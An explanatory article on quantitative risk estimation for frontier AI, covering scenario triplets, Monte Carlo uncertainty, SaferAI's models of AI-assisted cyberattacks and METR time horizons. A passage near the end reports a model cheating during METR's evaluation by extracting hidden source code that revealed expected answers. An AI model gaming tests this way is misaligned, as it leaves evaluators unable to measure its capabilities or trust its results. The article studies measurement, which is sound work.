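# Sensitivity analysis and scenario reporting for frontier AI risk estimates

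## What a risk estimate for a frontier AI system contains

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system, usually a large language model with its tools, that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems of its day. A risk estimate gives the probability that the system will contribute to harm and the size of that harm in deaths, injuries or money. Developers can use the estimate to help decide whether to train or release a system, and regulators can compare it with the risk they are willing to accept. Nuclear engineers have made estimates like this since the 1970s, but the practice is only a few years old in AI. Most published AI estimates are illustrations based on expert judgement, and nobody has yet checked them against actual outcomes.

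### Capability thresholds and risk estimates

AI developers mostly make their safety decisions without such estimates. They use capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network. A risk estimate would instead give the probability of a harm, for example a 5% chance per year that criminals use the model to cause more than $1 billion of damage if it is released (the numbers are made up). A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated risk, and other industries have had them for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

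One developer's framework reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines severity only loosely and gives no probability for any of its listed risks. Its "High" threshold covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where severe harm means thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The reviewers scored the framework at 0% for quantitative risk tolerance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, still found developers' thresholds largely qualitative or based on capability.

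The gap between a capability result and a risk estimate matters most when a developer wants to know how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose the developer adds identity checks and a monitor that cuts off suspicious accounts. The underlying model's capabilities are unchanged, so it is still over the threshold. The safeguards may change how many attackers get to use the model and how often they succeed, but the capability result includes neither. The developer should rerun its tests with the safeguards switched on, but the number of refused requests doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, since some attackers will move to another model or manage without one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

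In June 2024, Koessler and her co-authors advised developers to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They considered risk thresholds better in principle but risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. They also worried that a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate if it can release a system only when the estimate is below a threshold. Jackson and colleagues still call the field nascent more than two years later, so the advice probably still holds.

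### Risk as a list of scenarios

The standard definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They break the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}

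For an AI system, one row of the list might be "a criminal group uses the model to write ransomware and extorts a hospital", with a probability for the coming year and a loss in dollars.

Kaplan and Garrick present risk as a curve that gives, for every size of loss, the probability of a loss at least that large. To build it, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and keeps a running total of their probabilities, starting from the worst. A popular shortcut is to multiply each scenario's probability by its consequence and add up the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook page, gives this expected value as an often-used definition of risk and the set of triplets as the more general one. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shortcut misleading. A certain loss of $20 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 billion have the same expected value, but hardly anyone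 would prepare for them in the same way.

Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the risk triplets without the probabilities, which leaves what could happen and how bad it would be. The ocean, for example, is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it depends on whether you go by rowboat or ocean liner. Capability thresholds are closer to descriptions of hazard than of risk. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting them seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was.

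No list of scenarios is ever complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a row for "other" and give it a probability too, starting from the evidence that no such scenario has happened yet. That is real evidence for a reactor design with decades of operation behind it, but much weaker evidence for AI systems that are replaced within months by more capable ones. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their way of choosing scenarios favours historically common attacks over new combinations, such as an AI agent that spreads an AI worm. They think this is defensible for a twelve-month forecast.

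"Risk" is used here as safety standards define it, by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI.

### An invented example

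The following invented numbers describe one type of cyberattack, carried out with the help of one AI system. There are 100 attackers, each makes 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each successful attempt causes $1 million of damage on average.

100 attackers × 10 attempts × 0.02 = 20 successes a year

20 successes × $1 million = $20 million expected loss a year

Murray and colleagues build their models from the same four factors, but they break the success rate down by the steps of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to actual types of attack.

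Even this toy model gives a basis for debating whether a safeguard is worthwhile, which a capability threshold can't. If the same attackers would succeed in 1% of attempts without AI (another invented figure), the baseline risk is $10 million a year and the uplift from AI is another $10 million. A safeguard that lowers the success rate from 2% to 1.5% reduces the risk by $5 million a year, or half the uplift.

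### Chance variation and epistemic uncertainty

Even if all four numbers are exactly right, the count of successes will vary from year to year. With 1,000 independent attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, the count will fall between 12 and 29 in about 19 years out of 20. This is chance (aleatory) variation, and research into the attackers can't remove it.

Now suppose the 2% is a guess and the true value could just as easily be 1% or 4%. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and better evidence would shrink it. Touzet and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to dominate for advanced AI. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers have no blueprint from which to predict what a trained model will do.

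A good estimate separates how often something happens over many trials from how confident the analyst is. Kaplan and Garrick call the first "frequency" and the second "probability". For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that attacks cause losses above $50 million no more than once in ten years. Here "once in ten years" is the frequency, and 90% is the probability, which reflects how much the analyst knows. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) calls this two-part format the most general and by far the most useful way to express likelihood.

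Analysts usually carry uncertainty through to the result with Monte Carlo simulation. They replace each fixed number with a distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, multiplies the values and records the answer. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the recorded answers form a distribution of the result. In the invented example, each of the four numbers can be treated as a middle guess, with a 90% chance that the truth lies between half and double that value (and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If the draws are independent, 90% of the results fall between $5 million and $80 million. Setting all four numbers to their low ends gives $1.25 million, and setting them all to their high ends gives $320 million. The simulated range is much narrower because the four numbers are rarely all that low or all that high at once. Multiplying best guesses does not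 generally give the expected loss. Here the average result is about $28.5 million, compared with $20 million from multiplying the middle guesses, because doubling a number adds more to the loss than halving it removes.

Murray and colleagues run a single loop over the parameters. Each draw gives an average yearly loss under one set of assumptions, so the spread in their results reflects only epistemic uncertainty, not how losses vary from year to year. A two-level simulation would draw the parameters in an outer loop and simulate individual years in an inner one. They left out the inner loop to keep a first version simple. They say their method probably underestimates total risk where losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

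### What is missing from the single figure

A reader who sees only "$20 million a year" can't tell whose assumptions produced it. One analyst may expect 100 skilled attackers who succeed in 2% of their attempts, while another expects 1,000 amateurs who succeed in 0.2% of theirs. If each attacker makes ten attempts, both analysts expect 20 successes and arrive at $20 million. They should still disagree about how much identity checks would help, since the checks might turn away half the amateurs but hardly any professionals with stolen credentials. This is a reason to take all the factors from the same expert in each round of the simulation, as Murray and his co-authors do, so that the combined result never mixes one person's attackers with another's success rate.

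Multiplying the factors also relies on an unstated assumption that they don't vary together. For example, AI might be equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, 50 attackers succeed 1% of the time. If it helps a lot, 150 attackers succeed 3% of the time. The averages are still 100 attackers and 2%, but the expected number of successes is 2.5, so the expected loss is $25 million. Easier attacks would probably attract more attackers, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, but their model omits this link. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

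A risk estimate can also describe the losses in a bad year, which the expected loss doesn't show. A mean damage of $1 million could mean that every success costs about $1 million, or that 99 successes in 100 cost $100,000 and the remaining one costs $90.1 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year either way. But in the second case, about four years in five end with losses of around $2 million, and the rest end above $90 million. Roughly one year in 57 brings two or more of the large losses, for a total over $180 million. Losses in a typical year are far below $20 million, so someone who watched for three quiet years might well conclude that the estimate was far too high. Finance has measures for the high-loss end of the distribution, including value at risk and expected shortfall.

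### Four exercises that are easy to confuse

Analysts can examine a single estimate in several ways, and the names of these methods get mixed up. Uncertainty analysis estimates how wide the range of possible results is, given everything the analyst doesn't know. The range above, $5 million to $80 million with a probability of 90%, is the result of an uncertainty analysis.

Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs most affect the result. In the example the factors multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the loss, and a test that changes each by the same percentage can't distinguish them. They differ in how far each could plausibly be from its stated value. If incident records establish the number of attempts to within 10% but the success rate could be off by a factor of four, another month of research should go to the success rate. Murray and colleagues propose using sensitivity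 analysis this way, to find the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the estimate.

With scenario analysis the question becomes what follows if certain things are true. Say a new model doubles the number of attackers to 200 and raises their success rate to 3%. The expected loss is then $60 million a year. That is a conditional statement, with no claim about how likely the new model is. Trouble starts when someone publishes a low, a middle and a high scenario and readers take the outer two for the ends of a 90% range. (In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, by contrast, every scenario has its probability attached.)

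A stress test uses a deliberately severe scenario to see whether something holds. *Risk Assessment*, a set of course slides by Haugen and Rausand, distinguishes the worst case that is physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst credible case, which a reasonable person would still consider plausible. For the invented example, a stress test might assume that attackers get into a software supplier and hit 500 of its customers in one week, with each losing $5 million. It would then examine whether the developer could cut off the attackers' access within hours and whether there are enough incident responders to help all the victims. The $2.5 billion loss should not be included in the yearly average until someone gives it a probability. At one chance in a hundred per year, it would add $25 million, more than the entire original estimate.

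## From benchmark scores to expected losses

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, the most developed public attempt to turn a benchmark score into an expected loss in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains the models and their results, and Murray and colleagues explain the choices behind the method. They want to be able to claim, for example, that once an AI system passes a certain score, they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Such a claim is appealing partly because it can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly totals barely change, its builders know they need to fix an assumption.

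The method has six steps. SaferAI chose attack scenarios, split each one into risk factors and estimated the baseline risk. It then picked benchmarks as risk indicators, asked experts what each score would imply for each factor, and combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into steps

SaferAI described each possible attack by its attacker, target and method. It graded attackers on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the top cyber units of leading states. It discarded most combinations because they were unrealistic, historically rare or too similar to another one, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of cyberattacks, and a finding that AI raises the risk in most of them partly results from how SaferAI chose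 them.

The risk factors are the same four as in the invented example above: attackers, attempts, success rate and damage. To estimate the success rate, SaferAI broke each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they start. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", such as initial access (getting in) and lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others). SaferAI included a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would end the attack.

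One scenario has a gang of about ten people attacking small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware. They get in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. These are SaferAI's most likely values for each step without AI:

| Step | Chance of success, given that the attack has got this far |
|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 60% |
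| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Map the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather valuable data | 90% |
| Keep a channel open to the attackers | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% |
| Get the victim to pay | 30% |

Multiplying the first nine gives about 6.4%, so roughly one attempt in 16 ends with stolen data and encrypted systems. SaferAI's most likely values for the other factors are 10 gangs worldwide and 200 attempts per gang per year. That makes 2,000 attempts, 128 technical successes and 38 paid ransoms a year. This arithmetic only shows how the factors combine. SaferAI draws from a range for every factor and warns against simply combining most likely values, for the reason given earlier.

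Murray and colleagues contrast splitting an attack by probability with the approach of Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who look for steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources and measure how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Murray and colleagues chose probability because they think it carries over better to other kinds of risk.

### Where the baseline numbers come from

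SaferAI's figure of 10 gangs comes from a series of rough guesses. SaferAI started with about 700 affiliates, the groups that rent ransomware from its developers and carry out the attacks. It assumed that 200 of them are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those target businesses of the right size, which leaves 80. About 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32, and 29% of the 32 get in through software flaws. SaferAI gives a range of 1 to 40 gangs.

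The baseline loss depends heavily on the assumed share of ransomware attacks that involve a second form of extortion. Several security firms report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, but some of those gangs probably steal data without encrypting anything. SaferAI therefore used a different source, which found a second form of extortion in about 41% of attacks. If it had assumed 90%, it would have estimated about 21 gangs and twice the baseline loss.

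The number of attempts per gang was even harder to estimate, because attackers don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. SaferAI calculated 150 attempts a year from the working time of a ten-person team, 350 from the number of successful attacks per person, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The two higher figures both assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, so an error in the success rate would also distort the estimate of attempts.

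One outside expert reviewed each baseline model. SaferAI concedes that an expert who starts from a finished model may stay too close to its numbers. But it published the reasoning for the ransomware scenario factor by factor, so a critic can replace the 40% with another figure and see how the result changes.

In principle, the baseline describes a world in which attackers' AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in the model. But the baseline data come mostly from the two or three years before publication, and GPT-4o already solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. Some of the baseline attacks may therefore have had a little help from AI, which would make the estimated uplift slightly too small.

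### From a score to a task

SaferAI reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. Its measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards, and SaferAI used its hardest mode, in which the AI must find the flaw itself. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and merged the rankings. A human expert checked part of the result.

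For each risk factor, SaferAI used whichever of the two benchmarks seemed more relevant. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), which phishing and ransom negotiation depend on. For those factors, an expert has to guess how well a model can write a convincing email from how well it finds software flaws.

Experts can't easily say what "55% on Cybench" means for a ransomware gang. SaferAI therefore showed them individual tasks and told them to assume that the AI can solve the task shown and every easier one. Real systems can solve hard tasks while failing easier ones. The best BountyBench agent in SaferAI's data solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113. SaferAI then summed the ranks of all tasks, starting from the easiest, and stopped before the total passed 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 sum to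 105, and including the 15th would give 120, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks.

This substitution could matter a lot. An agent that occasionally finds a very difficult flaw may be more useful to a criminal than one that reliably finds 14 easy ones, or less useful if the criminal can't tell when the agent will succeed. SaferAI calls the procedure imperfect. It also notes that the agent had three tries at each task, which makes it look more capable, and that the benchmark's public leaderboard lacked results for newer models, which makes AI look less capable.

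### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. The nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For each factor and task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert gave 50 sets of numbers per round. After the first round, professional-grade forecasters led an online discussion of the disagreements, and then each expert answered again alone. To keep the work manageable, SaferAI left out any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI.

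Some of the disagreements had little to do with AI capability. The experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in more gangs. Several pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted by it, and that the LockBit group had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would use the time they saved to attack more often, which attracts more police attention. Persuading victims to pay was among the most disputed steps. A system trained heavily on coding may not be a better negotiator, and many companies have a fixed policy on ransoms.

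The answers show how difficult the estimation was. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. SaferAI also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as you might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

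For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by having one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer under five invented identities, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. Each prompt contained the baseline figures and a sequence of reasoning steps. SaferAI ran a single round because a second one didn't noticeably improve the estimates, and one human expert then looked through all the results for implausible values. This method made it practical to produce thousands of estimates. However, estimates from five identities on one model are less independent than estimates from five people, and one identity, a network defender, was described as tending towards "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities".

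### The product rule and the Bayesian network

To get the overall chance of success, SaferAI multiplies the chances for the individual steps:

*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁ | *B*) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁, *B*)

Here *s*ᵢ means the attackers succeed at step *i*, *B* is the benchmark level (or the baseline), and the vertical bar means "given". So the chance of spreading through a network covers only attackers who have already gained administrator rights, with AI at level *B*. This avoids treating the steps as independent, which would be wrong because a gang that gets through one step is probably better than average at the next. Each expert needs to assume success only at the previous step, since an attack that got that far must have succeeded at every earlier step.

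Attackers can sometimes complete a step in two ways. If they can try both and the two are independent, the chance of success is *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*), where *A* and *B* now stand for success by each route. With invented chances of 50% and 40%, that gives 70%.

SaferAI stores all of this in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from a quantity to one that depends directly on it. Each node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for each possible value of the nodes pointing to it. Analysts can therefore estimate one piece at a time instead of judging every combination of circumstances at once. In SaferAI's network, the benchmark nodes come first, and the value of each is the hardest task the AI can solve. Arrows lead from them to the number of attackers, the attempts, the steps and the damage, and from there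 to the total loss.

To get an estimate, a user sets the benchmark nodes to a chosen level and runs the Monte Carlo simulation, which takes each round's values from one randomly chosen expert. Because the same benchmark level affects several factors, a more capable AI can raise them all together. But the experts gave estimates only for the chain of successes, so the network can't be used to estimate other probabilities, such as the probability that attackers got in given that they failed to encrypt anything.

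### What the models estimate

SaferAI ran the models at two levels of AI capability. The "state of the art" setting represents the best benchmark results it had in October 2025. The "saturated" setting represents an AI that can solve all or nearly all of both benchmarks. Both settings assume that every attacker in the scenario has unrestricted access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with new measures.

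The uplift is the average loss with AI divided by the average baseline loss. At the state-of-the-art setting, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Phishing, then altering a genuine invoice | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three people | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| One to three people | Phishing for logins to resell | Higher |
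| Gang of about ten | Flooding a company's network with traffic | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware, small or medium-sized business | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware, large company | Lower |
| Leading hacking institution | Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Higher |
| Leading hacking institution | Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | Higher |
| Top state cyber unit | Theft of defence secrets | Lower |

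Estimated risk was significantly higher again at the saturated setting. The simulated experts' written reasons often describe narrow bottlenecks. For the major electricity supplier, for example, the reason given is consistently that late-2025 AI can't yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. If that's right, risk could stay nearly flat through several new models and then jump.

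Phishing has the largest rise at the state-of-the-art setting, but the benchmarks are least informative about it. The simulated experts justified their estimates by citing AI's ability to write personalised emails and research victims, which neither benchmark measures. Current AI may well have these abilities, but the estimate rests more on the language model's general assumptions about AI than on any test result.

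In the models, uplift does not vary consistently with attacker skill, and no single factor explains it across scenarios. SaferAI included two pairs of scenarios, each with a smaller and a larger target, to see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. For ransomware, the number of gangs attacking small businesses rose with AI, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For electricity suppliers, AI at the saturated setting drew more attackers towards the larger target, but successful attacks grew more against the smaller one.

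### Why risk appears to fall in two scenarios

Access to a better tool should not make attackers less dangerous, since they could choose not to use it. SaferAI offers two explanations for the falls in espionage and in ransomware against large companies, and thinks both contributed.

One is the friction that the simulated experts expected late-2025 AI to cause by misleading highly skilled attackers or slowing them down. They lowered several factors a little to account for it. Because the factors multiply, lowering each of six by 5% reduces the total by about 26%. The simulated experts acknowledged that a top state unit could probably avoid most of this friction, but they lowered the numbers anyway.

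The other explanation has nothing to do with attackers. SaferAI gave the simulated experts the baseline ranges, but they often returned much narrower and more symmetric ones. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose that the baseline for some factor runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10 (invented numbers). The average is 23.5 because the range extends so far above the most likely value. A simulated expert then decides that AI helps slightly, and gives a most likely value of 12 with a range of 6 to 20. The average falls by almost half, to 12.3, even though the most likely value rose by a fifth.

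This looks at least partly like an artefact. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. One campaign doesn't prove that AI raised the group's success rate, but it is hard to reconcile with falls that imply AI mostly hinders such attackers.

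The same problem probably affects the seven increases. SaferAI found that narrower ranges also pulled down individual factors in scenarios where the total went up, so the uplift implied by the simulated experts' beliefs may be larger than the published one. The problem arises because each ratio divides an average from the language model by an average from researchers working from incident data. Having the simulated experts re-estimate the baseline as well would show how much of the difference comes from AI and how much from the change in who made the estimate.

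### Simulated experts compared with human ones

The ransomware scenario for small and medium-sized businesses is the only one with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the ransom, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human experts' estimates of the uplift in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

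The gap gets so large because the estimates are multiplied. If one group's figures for both attackers and attempts are 70% lower, its total is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference. Probabilities have less room to diverge than estimates of the number of new gangs, which have no similar upper limit. Four of the steps in the table above already succeed at least 85% of the time, so SaferAI held them at their baseline values. Even if AI made all the other technical steps certain, the technical success rate could rise only from about 6% to 59%.

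The total risk from the humans' estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, while the total from the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell. It should not fall, because the question assumes that an AI that solves a harder task can also solve all the easier ones. The language model may have reacted to how relevant each task looked to the attack, or its sense of difficulty may have been more accurate than SaferAI's ranking. The humans saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give higher numbers for each harder task.

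In the state-of-the-art comparison, the human and simulated experts' estimates were for different Cybench tasks. The human experts had estimates for fewer tasks, so SaferAI had to use one that the fastest human team solved in 11 minutes, while the simulated experts' task took the fastest team 43 minutes. The human experts estimated more uplift even though their task was easier.

Nobody knows the true uplift, so we can't tell which group is closer to it. SaferAI suspects that its simulated results are systematically too low, because they resemble those of the more cautious human experts. If so, the other eight scenarios understate the risk by an unknown amount, and there is no particular reason to expect the same correction factor for phishing and sabotage.

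SaferAI calls the exact numbers illustrative and advises against using them for decisions at this stage. It considers them more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. Ranking scenarios still needs care, because narrower ranges lower the average most where the baseline was most lopsided, which could change the order. Comparing the two AI settings within one scenario is safer, because both estimates come from the same simulated experts.

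### Which setting describes AI systems in 2026

As of October 2026, SaferAI's "state of the art" setting is a year old. Its Cybench level comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran, and its BountyBench level comes from an agent built on OpenAI's older o3 model, which solved 12.5%. The setting is therefore best read as a lower bound for today's strongest systems.

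How close they are to the saturated setting is less certain and may differ between the benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% on Cybench in February 2025, so the best score rose by some 35 percentage points in roughly eight months. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 100% in the second half of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it makes it plausible that the Cybench half of the saturated setting already applies. BountyBench scores in SaferAI's data were much lower, and the saturated setting requires an AI that can find the flaw ranked hardest of the 47.

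So current systems most likely belong above the state-of-the-art setting, possibly with Cybench at or near saturation and BountyBench further from it. The network can represent this combination because users can set each benchmark separately. Placing a particular system would require its task-by-task results on both benchmarks. The BountyBench results deserve more attention because the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with its tasks than with Cybench's.

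### Asking whether a threshold has been crossed

Jackson and Raman's group at the University of California, Berkeley, also proposes Bayesian networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks, but uses them to ask when the risk from an AI system becomes intolerable, whereas SaferAI estimates how much victims will lose to attackers at a given level of AI. The group found that many developers' cyber thresholds are only weakly tied to evidence. Its white paper uses phishing as a case study to show how to break a general worry into measurable variables and recombine them into a risk estimate, but doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

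A Bayesian network is useful here mainly because it can combine different kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks, attack exercises and reports of real incidents, and update the estimate when new evidence arrives. In an invented example, a regulator will tolerate at most a 20% chance that yearly phishing losses pass some limit. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model greatly helps phishers. If it does, the chance of passing the limit is 50%, and if it doesn't, 5%. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%, which is tolerable.

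Then the developer runs an exercise in which the model writes phishing emails to volunteers, and the emails work well. The analysts believe that this would happen 90% of the time if the model greatly helps phishers and 30% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model greatly helps rises from 20% to 43%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The chance of passing the limit is now about 24%, and the model has crossed the threshold.

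SaferAI's models could also support a decision like this, since they produce a distribution that someone can compare with a limit. The threshold approach differs mostly in starting from the limit, which lets analysts concentrate on evidence that might move the answer across it and estimate the rest roughly. In the example, the conclusion depends heavily on how often a harmless model would pass the exercise by luck or because the volunteers were careless. If that rate were 50% instead of 30%, the same exercise result would raise the chance of exceeding the limit only to about 19%, which is within the regulator's tolerance.

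## When the capability measurement is itself uncertain

The estimate in the phishing example included the analysts' uncertainty about how much the new model helps attackers. In SaferAI's network, the user sets the benchmark level, so the resulting range covers uncertainty about gangs, attempts and ransoms, but not the chance that the benchmark is a wrong measure of the AI's capability.

In the invented cyberattack estimate, the expected loss was $20 million a year, or $60 million with a more capable model. If a test can't distinguish the two cases and analysts consider them equally likely, the expected loss is $40 million. Analysts who fix the capability at the lower level will get an answer near $20 million, however carefully they simulate everything else. They can avoid this error by drawing the capability level at random in each round, like any other input.

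An error in measuring capability changes the risk estimate more where risk rises steeply with capability. SaferAI's simulated experts expected risk for the major electricity supplier to stay nearly flat and then jump. In that case, mistaking a weak model for a middling one hardly changes the estimate, but a small error near the top of the scale could change it a lot.

### Three time horizons for one model

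METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, publishes a widely cited measure called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI has a 50% chance of success. (The AI itself usually works several times faster.) METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages their successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. Each AI then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

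*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β controls how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

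None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its skill. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most here. The choice also depends on the harm in question. Someone estimating the risk of cyberattacks might reasonably see stealing a hidden answer as a relevant skill, while someone estimating how far AI could automate research probably wouldn't.

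To see how the disagreement affects a risk estimate, suppose that expected losses are $20 million a year at a horizon of 11.3 hours and grow by a quarter each time the horizon doubles (the loss figure and the growth rate are invented). Expected losses are then about $36 million a year at 71 hours and about $56 million at 270 hours. The intervals matter even more, because losses range from $15 million to $30 million across the interval for the standard rule and from $21 million to $185 million across the one for discarded attempts.

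METR considers none of its three figures robust, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems a sensible use of the evidence, but the trend can't be used to tell whether this model is an exception, and the scores came from the company whose model METR was judging. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

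A wide interval matters less when both ends lead to the same conclusion. For the earlier model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessor. If a horizon of 350 minutes would still have counted as low risk, METR didn't need to narrow the range.

### Modelling choices behind a time horizon

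Even without cheating, the estimated time horizon depends on how the analyst fits the curve. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in METR's software that had penalised steep curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

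| Analysis of the same model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Adjustment for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, crediting the model with better results unexpectedly shortens its 50% time horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them it drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% time horizon instead almost doubles, to over two hours. An analyst who needs to know what attackers can do reliably would therefore draw the opposite conclusion from one who looks only at the 50% figure.

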